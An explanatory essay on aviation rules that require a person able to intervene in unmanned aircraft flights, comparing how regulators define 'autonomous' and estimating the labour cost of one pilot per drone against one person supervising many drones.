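# Human control requirements for unmanned aircraft and what they cost operators

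## What counts as an autonomous aircraft and what counts as human control

An unmanned aircraft flies without a pilot on board. Armed forces have used such aircraft for more than a century, and companies and public bodies now fly them to inspect structures, fight fires, search for missing people and deliver parcels. Aviation rules generally require that a person be able to intervene in the flight, and several regulators exclude aircraft that allow no intervention. Operators must therefore train and pay people to stand ready to step in. Regulators, operators and researchers disagree about how much human control is worth having. Some want a person able to intervene in every flight, some want one person to supervise many aircraft, and some would put the automated system in charge.

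The word "autonomous" causes much of the confusion in that dispute. In everyday speech it describes a drone that finds its own way, but in most aviation law it describes an aircraft whose flight nobody can override. A delivery drone that flies from depot to doorstep without anyone touching the controls is not autonomous in the legal sense if someone can override its flight, so a ban on autonomous aircraft does not itself limit automation.

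### The aircraft, the control station and the link between them

Operators and regulators use the term "unmanned aircraft system" because the aircraft needs other equipment to operate. *Integration of Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) in the National Airspace System* (2013), a planning document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides the system into the aircraft, the control station and the data link. The control station replaces the cockpit and, according to the FAA, may be in an office building, in a vehicle or outdoors. The remote pilot in command works there and has final authority and responsibility for the flight.

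A single command shows how the parts work together. Suppose a small drone is delivering a parcel eight kilometres away, and halfway there the remote pilot wants it to fly 20 metres higher. The pilot enters the new height at the control station, whose software turns it into a digital message. A transmitter sends the message to the aircraft, either directly or through a mobile network or satellite. A receiver on board passes it to the flight controller, the computer that keeps the aircraft stable, which compares the commanded height with the measured one and adjusts the motors until they match. The aircraft then transmits its height, position and battery state back to the station. The pilot knows the command took effect only when the new height appears on the display.

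The radio connection in this chain is the control link, which aviation documents usually call the command-and-control or C2 link. In a working paper, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, describes it as a logical connection, whatever the physical means, that carries control inputs to the aircraft and the aircraft's status back. The flight controller makes its own corrections on board many times a second, without radio. This is why a drone can stay in the air after the link fails, and why even a "manual" pilot of a four-rotor drone never sets the speed of each rotor by hand.

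Links can also degrade without failing. The first international standards for them, ICAO's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2021), became applicable only on 26 November 2026. Sierra Leone's version, SLCAA's *Part 10F Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2024), distinguishes a temporary interruption from a lost link. During an interruption, the link may be missing, intermittent, too slow or too unreliable to trust. It counts as lost once the interruption exceeds a set period, the "lost C2 Link decision time". Until then, a pilot whose commands arrive late officially still has a link but does not have full control.

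Under EU rules, a flight is within visual line of sight when the remote pilot can keep the aircraft in continuous, unaided view, well enough to steer it clear of other aircraft, people and obstacles. Every other flight is beyond visual line of sight, even if the pilot has a picture from an on-board camera. The FAA's 2013 glossary also counts visual contact by an observer as within visual line of sight. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, most commercial operators in the United States need an individual waiver unless a pilot or a chain of observers can watch the drone throughout the flight. The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final text had been under federal review since July.

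When an unmanned aircraft is out of the pilot's sight, the pilot can't watch for other aircraft around it, so equipment has to detect them and keep clear of them. The industry calls this detect and avoid. Whether the pilot can see the aircraft doesn't determine who is in control, because a pilot can fly by hand beyond visual line of sight, and software can fly a whole route while its supervisor watches.

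### One delivery under three kinds of control

If the same parcel flight is under manual control, the pilot steers throughout with two sticks and a video picture, and the drone hovers or drifts if the pilot stops steering. Under supervision by high-level commands, a person approves a route and presses "launch", and the drone climbs, follows the route, lowers the parcel and comes home. The supervisor watches a map and can order it to wait, divert, return or land, but normally doesn't need to touch anything. If the designers remove the possibility of intervention, the drone may fly the same route with the same software, except that nobody can call it back after take-off because it has no receiver or its software is set to ignore commands.

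Engineers describe a person's role in such arrangements in terms of a control loop. A human in the loop must act or approve before something happens. For example, a drone hovers over a garden until someone confirms that no child is standing below. A human on the loop watches while the aircraft acts by itself, and can override it. A human out of the loop cannot affect the outcome. People also use "out of the loop" for a supervisor who could intervene but has stopped paying attention, which is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

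A single flight usually mixes these positions. The supervisor may be on the loop for navigation, in the loop for releasing the parcel, and out of the loop for the speed of each rotor. In *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft, Shively (2017) therefore objects to calling a whole aircraft "automated" or "manual". An aircraft may navigate between waypoints by itself while its pilot handles all communication by hand, and many aircraft cruise automatically but need a pilot for take-off and landing. Shively also cites work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that divides a single task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. Scales that give an entire drone one "level of autonomy" leave out most of these differences.

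### What regulators mean by "autonomous"

ICAO set the pattern for defining autonomous aircraft in Circular 328, its 2011 guidance on unmanned aircraft. The glossary of ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency, uses the same wording, defining an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the ...". The definition does not depend on the aircraft's intelligence. The circular excludes fully autonomous operations from its scope, along with free balloons, which have no software, and other aircraft that nobody can manage in real time.

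Two years later, the FAA's roadmap applied the term "autonomous operations" to any design that "precludes any person from affecting the normal operations of the aircraft". "Any person" includes people other than the pilot, so an aircraft that a dispatcher could override would presumably not count as autonomous. The word "normal" excludes breakdowns from the definition. The roadmap was a plan for bringing unmanned aircraft into US airspace, not a regulation.

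The European Commission set a binding definition in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019). The regulation defines an autonomous operation, rather than an autonomous aircraft, as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". In *The regulation of unmanned aircraft systems in the European Union*, Truxal and Scott (2024) expect the distinction between autonomous and automatic flight to matter for liability as well as safety, once accident claims also involve the EU's separate rules on artificial intelligence.

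The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which publishes guidance on that regulation, has explained the word quite differently to the public. *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) describes an autonomous drone as one that flies safely without a pilot's intervention, using artificial intelligence to "cope with all kinds of unforeseen and unpredictable emergency situations". An automatic drone follows a route that the operator set beforehand, and needs a remote pilot to take over when something happens that it wasn't programmed to handle.

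ICAO, the FAA and the Commission all define an autonomous aircraft by whether a person can intervene, while EASA's public explanation defines it by what the machine can do. Engineers tend to prefer EASA's approach. ASTM International, a standards body whose definition appears in *Autonomous Operations Basics*, calls an entity autonomous only if it has both the ability and the authority to "independently determine a new course of action" when it has no plan to follow.

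The EU regulation and EASA's public explanation can classify ordinary designs in opposite ways. Under the regulation, a drone that follows a fixed route and has no radio receiver operates autonomously, because the pilot cannot intervene. Under EASA's explanation, the same drone is not autonomous, because it cannot handle unexpected events, and it is not properly automatic either, because nobody can take over. A drone that replans around storms and engine failures by itself but obeys a supervisor's commands is autonomous under EASA's explanation but not under the regulation.

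The trade uses "autonomous" even more loosely. A photo caption in AIN's *International Skies Open Wider with ICAO's Latest Drone Regulations* (2024) presents ICAO's new standards for remotely piloted aircraft as a policy on "autonomous aircraft", the one kind of aircraft those standards leave out. A paper submitted to the ICAO Assembly describes cargo delivery by remotely piloted aircraft under a central control centre as "autonomous". EASA's own application form, in *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions*, lists "autonomous" as a flight mode alongside "manual" and "automatic", though a mode that the pilot can switch off in mid-flight would not meet the regulation's definition.

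An automated aircraft flies itself along a planned route, but a person can still intervene. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) call this automatic operation and distinguish it from autonomous operation. The UK CAA's guidance on the same definition, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, uses "automatic" and "automated" interchangeably.

### An abort button and a failed link

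Two cases put the definitions under strain. One drone flies its entire route by itself, but its supervisor has an abort button. The other normally obeys a remote pilot, but its control link has just failed. On a literal reading the texts sort them like this:

| Text | What decides | Whole route automated, with an abort button | Control link failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Circular 328 | Whether the aircraft allows a pilot to intervene | Not autonomous | Probably not autonomous: the aircraft accepts commands by design |
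| FAA roadmap | Whether the design shuts everybody out of normal operation | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| European Commission regulation | Whether the remote pilot is able to intervene during the operation | Not autonomous | Autonomous, until EASA's guidance excludes it |
| EASA public explanation | Whether the drone copes safely with the unforeseen | Depends on the software | Depends on the software |

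How much control an abort button provides depends on what it does. It might send the drone home, land it on the spot or cut the motors. All of these are interventions in the ordinary sense, although one could argue that cutting the motors ends a flight rather than manages it. The FAA roadmap bars autonomous operations and in the next sentence gives the pilot in command "full control, or override authority to assume control at all times" in normal operation. Somebody who can stop a drone but not steer it can affect its operation without assuming control of it. Such a drone does not count as autonomous, but it may still offer less human control than the FAA had in mind.

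In its guidance, EASA describes automatic operation as flight in which the pilot can intervene "at any time". A flight would not meet that description if the pilot's intervention button stopped working for the last ten seconds of the descent.

Besides defining autonomous aircraft, ICAO's manual on remotely piloted aircraft described an autonomous operation as one in which a remotely piloted aircraft is "operating without pilot intervention in the management of ...". Shively pointed out that flight after a lost link fits this description exactly. Since the manual also put autonomous aircraft and their operations out of scope, ICAO had accidentally excluded lost-link flight from its panel's work, though six chapters of the manual discuss it. The description is even broader than Shively's complaint suggests. It doesn't require that intervention be impossible, so it also covers an uneventful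 delivery that the pilot merely watches.

EASA does not count a phase of flight as autonomous if the pilot has lost the ability to intervene because the link has failed or emergency procedures are running. The British CAA gives the example of a drone that returns home automatically after losing its link. This exclusion seems right, because a lost link is a fault in an aircraft that people meant to control. If every radio failure made a flight autonomous, no operator could promise to avoid autonomous flight. But neither regulator deals with a route planned through a valley that has no radio coverage. The operator knows in advance that the pilot will be unable to intervene there, perhaps for several minutes on every trip, so it is doubtful that this counts as losing the link.

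Shively proposed another test, based on the software. A deterministic system, which follows pre-set rules and always gives the same output for the same input, counts as automation even if the pilot has lost the link or never had a way to intervene. A nondeterministic system, whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict, counts as "human/autonomy teaming" while a pilot can intervene and as autonomy once the pilot cannot. A drone that flies home on a stored route after losing its link therefore stays automated, as the drafters wanted. But repeatable behaviour is not always predictable. A trained neural network with fixed settings can return the same output for the same input every time and still surprise its designers on an input they never tried, so Shively's test does not clearly classify it.

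His scheme's heading for normal control, "Pilot is informed and can intervene", includes a condition that the legal definitions lack. The definitions from ICAO, the FAA and the Commission require only that intervention be possible. A supervisor with a working link and thirty drones on the screen meets that requirement for all thirty, even if one is showing a warning light that the supervisor hasn't noticed.

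## The case for a person able to intervene in every flight

Regulators that require human control mostly ask only that someone be able to intervene, even if that person seldom does. This condition underlies a treaty, a set of international standards and several national rules. They differ in how much control they require, and some have wide exceptions.

### Article 8 of the Chicago Convention

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs international civil aviation and created ICAO, covers "pilotless aircraft" in Article 8. Such an aircraft may fly over a country only with that country's special authorisation and on its terms. Every country must also ensure that pilotless flights in areas open to civil aircraft are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft".

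The first sentence is older than the convention. ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015) traces it to a 1929 protocol, by which time both remotely controlled and uncontrolled aircraft had existed for more than a decade. India's delegation proposed almost the same words at Chicago, as Fiallos Pazmino recounts in *Legal perspectives on the cross-border operations of unmanned aircraft systems* (2019). He also points out that "without a pilot" can mean either that nobody on board is flying the aircraft or that nobody anywhere is. In 2003 an ICAO conference endorsed a text that applies the article to both cases, covering aircraft under full remote control and those "programmed and fully autonomous", and the ICAO Assembly agreed a year later.

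Article 8 lets countries permit autonomous aircraft. An aircraft that nobody can override needs the same permission as one with a remote pilot. Requests for unmanned flights of any kind were still uncommon when ICAO surveyed its members in 2016. Of the 61 countries that replied, 26 had received a request from a foreign operator in the previous two years, and Fiallos Pazmino reports that those countries approved 80% of the requests.

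The article's second sentence better supports the case for human control. ICAO infers from it that the drafters wanted "a measure of control" over every pilotless aircraft. But the article doesn't specify who should exercise that control or how. A person could do so over a radio link. A government could also remove the danger to civil aircraft by closing a strip of airspace to all other traffic and sending a pre-programmed aircraft along it.

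Article 3 bis gets much less attention but arguably supports the regulators better. If a civil aircraft flies over a country's territory without authority, the country may order it to land at a particular airport, and the aircraft must comply. Nobody can make it comply if it accepts no commands after take-off. ICAO concludes that a remote pilot must be able to follow such orders, including those given as visual signals, and divert to the airport.

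### ICAO's exclusion of autonomous flight and its new standards

In September 2009 ICAO's study group on unmanned aircraft concluded that only remotely piloted aircraft could fly alongside manned ones in shared airspace and at aerodromes, and it then narrowed its work to those aircraft. The 2015 manual therefore leaves out autonomous aircraft. It also excludes operations in which one control station manages several aircraft at once, and foresees only one aircraft per station at a time in shared airspace.

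The manual omits autonomous aircraft but does not prohibit them. In practice, this leaves them with no international standards to qualify under. ICAO also treated the exclusion as temporary. Its *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS) Concept of Operations for International IFR Operations* (2017) covers flight under instrument flight rules (IFR), which allow pilots to fly by instruments without relying on a view outside. The document also omits fully autonomous aircraft, but ICAO expected to add them in later editions, along with the control of several aircraft by one pilot, because operators were already pursuing both.

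ICAO has issued the standards for remotely piloted aircraft in stages, as annexes to the Chicago Convention. Its Council adopted the newest, Part IV of Annex 6, on 18 March 2024. Part IV became effective on 22 July 2024, with an applicability date of 26 November 2026, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's national version, *Operation of Aircraft* (2025). *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, published on ICAO's news site Uniting Aviation, gives the same dates. Freight News reports the same November date for the rules on certifying aircraft and control stations. In March 2026, ICAO was still finalising provisions on air traffic management, the interception of remotely piloted aircraft, and detect and avoid, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO "agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration"* (2026).

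| ICAO standards | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Annexes 2 and 7 | First rules of the air and registration rules for remotely piloted aircraft | Adopted March 2012 |
| Annex 1 | Remote pilot licences | Applicable since 3 November 2022 |
| Annex 8 | Airworthiness of aircraft and control stations | Applicable since 26 November 2026 |
| Annex 10, Volume VI | Control link | First edition applicable since 26 November 2026; further provisions in preparation |
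| Annex 6, Part IV | Operators and flight operations | Applicable since 26 November 2026 |
| Several annexes | Air traffic management, interception, detect and avoid, aerodromes | In preparation in March 2026 |

When ICAO announced Part IV, it listed three requirements for international flight: a remote pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator certificate. The operator of an autonomous aircraft could not meet the first because the aircraft has no remote pilot.

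Part IV applies only to international flights in the "certified" category, where the risk is high enough for regulators to use the methods of manned aviation. These flights are a small share of unmanned flying. Most parcel deliveries, for example, are lower-risk and fall outside it. Part IV also does not yet support carrying people.

Within that category, the standards require much more than naming a responsible pilot. Under the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's version, the remote pilot in command is responsible from the moment the aircraft is ready to move until it has come to rest and its engine has stopped. Several people may take turns in that role during a long flight. The crew may not begin a take-off if the control link is too poor for safe control. In the air, the pilot must declare the link lost once it no longer allows active management of the flight "in a safe and timely manner".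 The aircraft must then be able to follow "a pre-programmed and predictable flight profile". If one control station hands the aircraft to another, the first pilot stays responsible until the second confirms control.

Only one station may actively control an aircraft at a time, so that two pilots can't send it conflicting commands. This rule is easy to confuse with the expectation in the manual that a station would control only one aircraft.

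### American rules in 2013 and now

The FAA's 2013 roadmap lists fourteen requirements and assumptions for unmanned aircraft in the national airspace. One is that "Each PIC [pilot in command] controls only one UA [unmanned aircraft]", and the next is that "Autonomous operations are not permitted."

Neither assumption covers small drones that stay within the crew's sight, because the whole list leaves them out. A footnote to the one-aircraft assumption also allows a formation with several pilots, or a "swarm" under a single pilot, to cross the national airspace on its way to or from restricted airspace, if the FAA has issued a certificate of waiver or authorisation. The footnote on autonomous operations only defines the term and makes no exception. The rest of the list assumes that every aircraft files an instrument flight plan and carries a transponder, which reports its identity and height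 to controllers. The list suits a large aircraft among airliners far better than a parcel drone over a suburb, and it is a plan from 2013, not a statement of current American law.

Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, in force since 2016, governs most commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). It requires the remote pilot in command to be able to direct the aircraft well enough to comply with the rules, but it does not explicitly forbid autonomous flight. The FAA's guidance on Part 107 allows a drone to follow a stored route on autopilot, as long as the pilot can change its route or height or order it to land immediately. The guidance calls such a flight "autonomous", the reverse of the roadmap's usage.

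Part 107 also limits each person to one aircraft at a time and requires the crew to keep it in sight. The FAA can waive both limits, but its list of waivable provisions does not include the requirement that the pilot be able to direct the aircraft. Part 107 therefore lets a small drone fly itself under supervision but bars one that nobody can override, unless its operator obtains an exemption from the regulation itself.

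Heavier drones come under Part 91, the general operating rules for aircraft, usually with exemptions from requirements that make no sense without a cockpit. Part 91 does not mention autonomous aircraft either. It makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, with final authority over it. Whoever operates an aircraft must watch for others, and pilots must follow air traffic control instructions. Each duty belongs to a person, so an operator with no person able to intervene could not carry them out. This is closer to an assumption that a pilot exists than to a ban, since the FAA can exempt an operator from particular duties if it accepts a substitute. The proposed Part 108 would rewrite many of these duties for routine flights beyond visual line of sight.

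### Canada's change from "immediate control" to "designed to allow"

From 9 January 2019 until 31 March 2025, section 901.32 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2019) forbade pilots to operate an autonomous system, or any other system for which they were "unable to take immediate control of the aircraft". The current version, in the *Canadian Aviation Regulations*, forbids them to operate a system "not designed to allow pilot intervention in the management of a flight".

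Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2025) removed the word "autonomous" from the section and repealed its definition, but the ban remains. The new wording follows ICAO's definition of an autonomous aircraft almost word for word, so the ban applies to the aircraft ICAO calls autonomous.

Canada dropped its requirement for immediate control and now requires only that the system's design allow intervention. The change affects how the rule applies to three example flights. In the first, the supervisor has a stop button that makes the drone land on the spot, but cannot steer it. Under the old text, a prosecutor could argue that landing a drone isn't the same as taking control of it. Under the new text, the button is a form of intervention that the designers provided. In the second, a drone crosses a valley with no radio coverage for two minutes. Its pilot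 plainly could not take immediate control there, but the system's design allows intervention. In the third, one person supervises ten drones and might be able to take immediate control of any one of them, but hardly of two that need help at the same time. This is not a problem under the new text, because the requirement applies only to the design.

The amendment changed the test from what the pilot could do during the flight to what the manufacturer built. The wording may have changed because the amendment was part of a package that opened up flight beyond visual line of sight, where immediate control is harder to guarantee. Canadian law now bars drones that nobody can override, but it is much more lenient than before towards drones that someone could override after a short delay.

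### The European Union's ban in one category

European rules sort unmanned flights by risk. In the "open" category, operators can fly without authorisation but must stay within fixed limits, such as keeping the drone in sight and below 120 metres. In the "specific" category, the operator normally assesses the risks and obtains approval from the national authority. The rules for the "certified" category are much like those for manned aviation.

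The EU bans autonomous drones only in the open category, which covers the lightly regulated flights that most hobbyists and many small businesses make. EASA says they may fly in the specific and certified categories. It explains that an autonomous drone needs closer checks against the technical requirements than the open category provides for, whereas in the specific category an authority can examine the evidence and decide how much to require. An operator may apply to fly an autonomous drone in the specific category, but the authority may refuse.

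### Why regulators want a person

The documents give their reasons in scattered places. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone must keep each aircraft clear of the others, and the law gives that duty to a person who keeps watch.
2. Air traffic controllers manage traffic by giving instructions to pilots, mostly by voice, and some of those instructions depend on a pilot looking out.
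3. Flights run into events that the designers did not foresee.
4. Regulators cannot yet verify that software will handle such events safely.
5. Someone must be responsible for each flight, and it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot affect.
6. So every flight in shared airspace needs a person able to intervene.

The first premise comes from a long-standing safety rule in flying, see and avoid. Part 91 requires each person operating an aircraft to watch for and avoid other aircraft when the weather permits, even when air traffic control is directing the flight. Part 107 adds that a small drone must give way to all other aircraft. The FAA acknowledged in 2013 that a remote pilot has no direct way to see and avoid other aircraft. It called the equipment that might replace the pilot's eyes immature and expected to need new rules before operators could rely on it. In 2017,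 ICAO still held that remotely piloted aircraft could not match a pilot on board.

But this premise supports human control less than it first appears to. Beyond visual line of sight, a remote pilot can't see the other aircraft either, and depends on the same detect and avoid equipment that an autonomous aircraft would use. Under ICAO's concept, this equipment should inform the pilot, but may have to act automatically if the link fails. The concept also doesn't require designers to provide an override where a person could not use it safely in time, such as during a manoeuvre to avoid an imminent collision. The regulators' own scheme therefore relies on the machine in the last seconds. A person is more useful a minute or two earlier, when there is still time to choose between slowing down, turning and landing.

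The premise about air traffic control is stronger, at least near airports. In an example the FAA uses, a controller tells an aircraft to turn left onto a heading of 270 degrees and stay at 25,000 feet. The pilot repeats the instruction, turns the aircraft and checks the altitude. Under the roadmap, controllers cannot steer an unmanned aircraft directly, so the instruction takes effect only through its pilot. Software could in principle do the pilot's part, but the FAA pointed out that no standard specified how quickly a pilot must respond. Controllers accepted a reasonable delay, and engineers could not design equipment to do the same job without a specified response time.

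Visual clearances are harder still. A controller may ask a pilot to keep another aircraft in sight and follow it to the runway, which the FAA conceded a remote pilot usually cannot do. Here too, the human is no better placed than the software to carry out the instruction, but a remote pilot can answer "unable" and agree on another plan with the controller. This ability matters a great deal for a cargo aircraft approaching a busy airport, but very little for a parcel drone 60 metres above a suburb, whose supervisor may never speak to a controller. Its value also depends on present equipment, since ICAO expects some pilots and controllers to communicate by data message, which software handles more easily than speech.

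The regulators' most persuasive examples involve unforeseen events. For example, a large delivery drone might lose power above a town when its stored emergency landing place is a park where a festival has started since the operator planned the route. A supervisor who notices the crowd can send the drone to the river instead and lose the aircraft. The standards in Part IV call for this kind of judgement. In the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's version, remote pilots must put the safety of people on the ground before the recovery of the aircraft. They must also reassess their emergency landing areas during the flight, taking account of outdoor gatherings and the possibility of landing on water. If an emergency forces them to break a local rule, they must tell the authorities without delay and, where the country requires it, send a report, normally within ten days.

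Having a person able to intervene is a real advantage because nobody can write every justified breach of the rules into software beforehand. But the person has to notice the circumstances that justify a breach, such as a festival. According to the same standards, remote pilots may be unable to make out details on the ground and may depend much more than other pilots on plans made before take-off.

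EASA's stated reason for requiring a person able to intervene is verification. Before approving a drone that nobody can override, an authority needs evidence that the software will act safely in every situation it is likely to meet, including ones that no test covered. If a supervisor can intervene, the authority can accept weaker evidence about the software, provided it also has evidence that the override works, that the link is reliable and that the supervisor will use both in time. The override and the link can be assessed through ordinary engineering, but regulators have often just assumed that the supervisor will act in time.

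If the objection to autonomous aircraft is that nobody has verified them, that justifies a ban only until somebody does, and a permanent ban would need a different justification. The EU's rule takes this form, banning autonomous aircraft where no authority checks the operation and offering a route to approval where one does.

Even with better software, someone would still need to be responsible for each flight and have authority over it. In its 2007 policy, which the roadmap repeats, the FAA calls the pilot in command essential to safe manned flight and applies the same idea to unmanned aircraft. ICAO derives the role from the rules of the air, under which the pilot in command is responsible for obeying the rules and has final authority over the aircraft, whether on board or not. A pilot who must answer for the flight needs the power to refuse an unsafe instruction from the company. If the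 company can overrule its pilots, it shouldn't be able to blame them afterwards.

Together, the premises make a good case for having someone able to intervene in flights that share airspace with other aircraft. Justifying one pilot for each aircraft requires a further premise, that people who divide their attention between several aircraft will intervene too late. Only measurements of human performance can settle whether that is true.

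### The supervisor who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish challenged the premise about responsibility in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can end up as a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

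One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly the airliner by hand at high altitude, at night, and stalled it. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that accounts of the crash concentrated on those mistakes and gave less weight to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at the manual flying they then had to do.

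A road accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits her description even better. A test car that Uber had fitted with self-driving software struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software had failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed that job, which was to watch a machine that almost always drove without her help.

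This could happen with drones. A supervisor could get a warning three seconds before a collision, have no time to understand it, and still be legally responsible. ICAO's concept of operations comes close to building in this problem. It requires every design to keep responsibility and liability with the operator and its flight crew, but allows designs without an override where events move too fast or the task is too complex for human intervention to be reasonable. Together, these provisions leave the crew liable in situations where ICAO accepts that they could do nothing.

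Defenders of human control can point out that the "operator" in aviation law is normally the company, and that newer standards give the company duties of its own. Under the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's version of Part IV, the operator must manage fatigue within limits that the state sets or approves, write procedures for lost links, and keep records of its crews' duty and rest. After an accident, investigators can therefore ask who drew up the roster as well as who was at the screen. Removing the supervisor would not settle who is to blame either. An injured bystander would still need somebody to answer for the flight, and the manufacturer, software supplier and operator might each blame the others.

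The strongest part of the reply to Elish's objection is that a rule can turn nominal control into real control. If pilots must be able to take control at once, a company that leaves them unable to do so is operating illegally, and they have grounds to refuse the flight. Pilots had those grounds under Canada's 2019 text, but they have weaker ones under the current text, because a system's design can satisfy it even when the person at the console has no practical chance of using the override. Elish's objection is therefore strongest against the weakest intervention rules, and Canada is moving towards a weaker one.

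So the reply works only where a rule also ensures that a supervisor has the time, information and attention needed. Part IV partly does this through its conditions on the link and on fatigue. Canada's section 901.32 currently does not specify how quickly a pilot must be able to act or how many other aircraft that pilot may be watching.

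## The case for one person supervising many aircraft, and what a pilot for each one costs

Delivery companies mostly accept that a person should answer for every flight, but they object to paying a separate pilot for each aircraft when it follows a stored route by itself and the pilot mainly watches. Parts of the FAA are sympathetic. The agency's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) presents automation as a way to "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions".

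*Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) sets out this view in more detail. It compiles the ideas of one subgroup of a NASA-convened working group of government and industry experts, and is neither a consensus of the working group nor NASA's official position. The "m" stands for a small number of remote pilots and the "N" for the larger number of aircraft they have in the air at once. The pilots remain "supervising, responsible, and accountable", while automation flies the aircraft and makes many of the decisions, including some that affect safety. Depending on the design, a pilot may only be able to give high-level commands. The subgroup expects such operations to let companies grow and to cut costs, which would open the service to more people.

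The argument depends on how little a pilot has to do on a normal flight. UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, uses a four-rotor drone, the Matternet M2. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), which permitted its deliveries, describes a drone that follows a route the crew cannot alter. The pilot can only command it to hold, reverse course, resume or make an emergency landing. When radar detects another aircraft nearby, the drone's icon on the pilot's screen turns yellow and the system sounds "caution, caution". If the two are on course to pass within both 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally and 250 feet (76 metres) vertically, the icon turns red and the pilot must manoeuvre. Without an alert or a fault, the pilot has almost nothing to do between launch and landing and could watch a second drone.

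But the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that because the same design gives the pilot little or no operational control, the control link has to be extremely reliable and the operator needs procedures that keep the drone in its assigned airspace. The FAA agreed about the link and required UPS to assess coverage in every area where it flies.

### What one pilot per aircraft costs

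A company that staffs one control seat around the clock has to cover 168 hours a week. At 40 hours each, that takes 4.2 people, before allowing for leave and training. Longer hours don't reduce that number much. The UPS exemption limits crew members to 50 hours of duty a week, with at least one full day off, and even at that limit the seat needs 3.4 people.

Real organisations need far more than the 4.2 pilots that the bare arithmetic gives. In 2015 the US Air Force's normal standard, which it was struggling to meet, was ten crews, each with a pilot and a sensor operator, for every "combat air patrol", meaning one aircraft on station continuously. Leave, training, briefings and other duties account for much of the difference. In 2011 the *Los Angeles Times* reported an Air Force estimate that keeping one Predator drone aloft for 24 hours took at least 168 people, including mechanics and the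 analysts who study its video.

If those two figures are comparable, only about 20 of the 168 people are aircrew. Letting one pilot fly several Predators would then save only a small part of the total, because each video feed would still need its analysts. A parcel drone has no analysts, so the pilot is a much larger share of its cost. This is one reason delivery companies push so hard for more aircraft per pilot.

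A second example expresses that share in dollars. Suppose a pilot costs $50 an hour and each delivery occupies an aircraft for 15 minutes, including the flight home. Pilot time then costs $12.50 per delivery if each pilot supervises one aircraft, and about $0.63 if each supervises twenty.

| Aircraft per pilot | Pilot cost per delivery | Saving compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.50 | – |
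| 5 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| 20 | $0.63 | $1.88 |
| 100 | $0.13 | $0.50 |

The consulting firm McKinsey made a similar estimate in 2023. It put the cost of a single drone delivery at about $13.50, most of it labour, and expected this to fall to $2 or less if one person could run twenty drones.

Most of the saving comes from the first few aircraft each pilot supervises. Going from one to five saves $10 a delivery, while going from twenty to a hundred saves 50 cents. A regulator that accepts five aircraft per pilot but has doubts about a hundred can therefore allow most of the economic benefit without resolving those doubts. Fifty cents still matters to a company that makes thousands of deliveries a day, but it is unlikely to determine whether drone delivery can compete with a van.

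The table also assumes that every aircraft is always flying, which no delivery service achieves. Food orders, for example, come mostly at lunchtime and in the evening. If on average only five of a pilot's twenty aircraft are in the air, the pilot cost is $2.50 a delivery, the same as if the pilot supervised five aircraft that were always flying.

Idle time is even more expensive at small sites. If a shop sends out two deliveries an hour and its pilot is busy for half of that time, each delivery costs $25 in pilot time. If one pilot in a distant control room looks after four such shops, the cost falls to $6.25 per delivery, even though only two drones are in the air on average. For a company with many quiet sites, permission for one pilot to serve several sites may be worth more than permission to fly dozens of drones from one site. The FAA sets separate limits on the number of aircraft and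 the number of "operations bases" per pilot.

The effect on hiring is large at the volumes companies now report. Zipline (2026), an American drone delivery company, told an ICAO event in May that it makes 3,000 deliveries a day across several countries. If each took 15 minutes, an average of 31 aircraft would be in the air. Giving each aircraft its own pilot around the clock would require about 131 people working 40 hours a week. With one pilot for every twenty aircraft, there would be two seats to fill, which would require about nine people. Zipline's longer flights and daily peaks would raise both figures, and pilots in different countries could not all share the work.

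### Observers, control rooms and applications

Before removing pilots, companies tried to remove visual observers, the people who watch the sky near a drone and warn its pilot about other aircraft. Under the UPS exemption, a flight that relies on observers needs enough of them to watch the airspace for at least two miles (3.2 kilometres) in every direction from the drone. Trees, buildings or poor visibility can increase the number needed.

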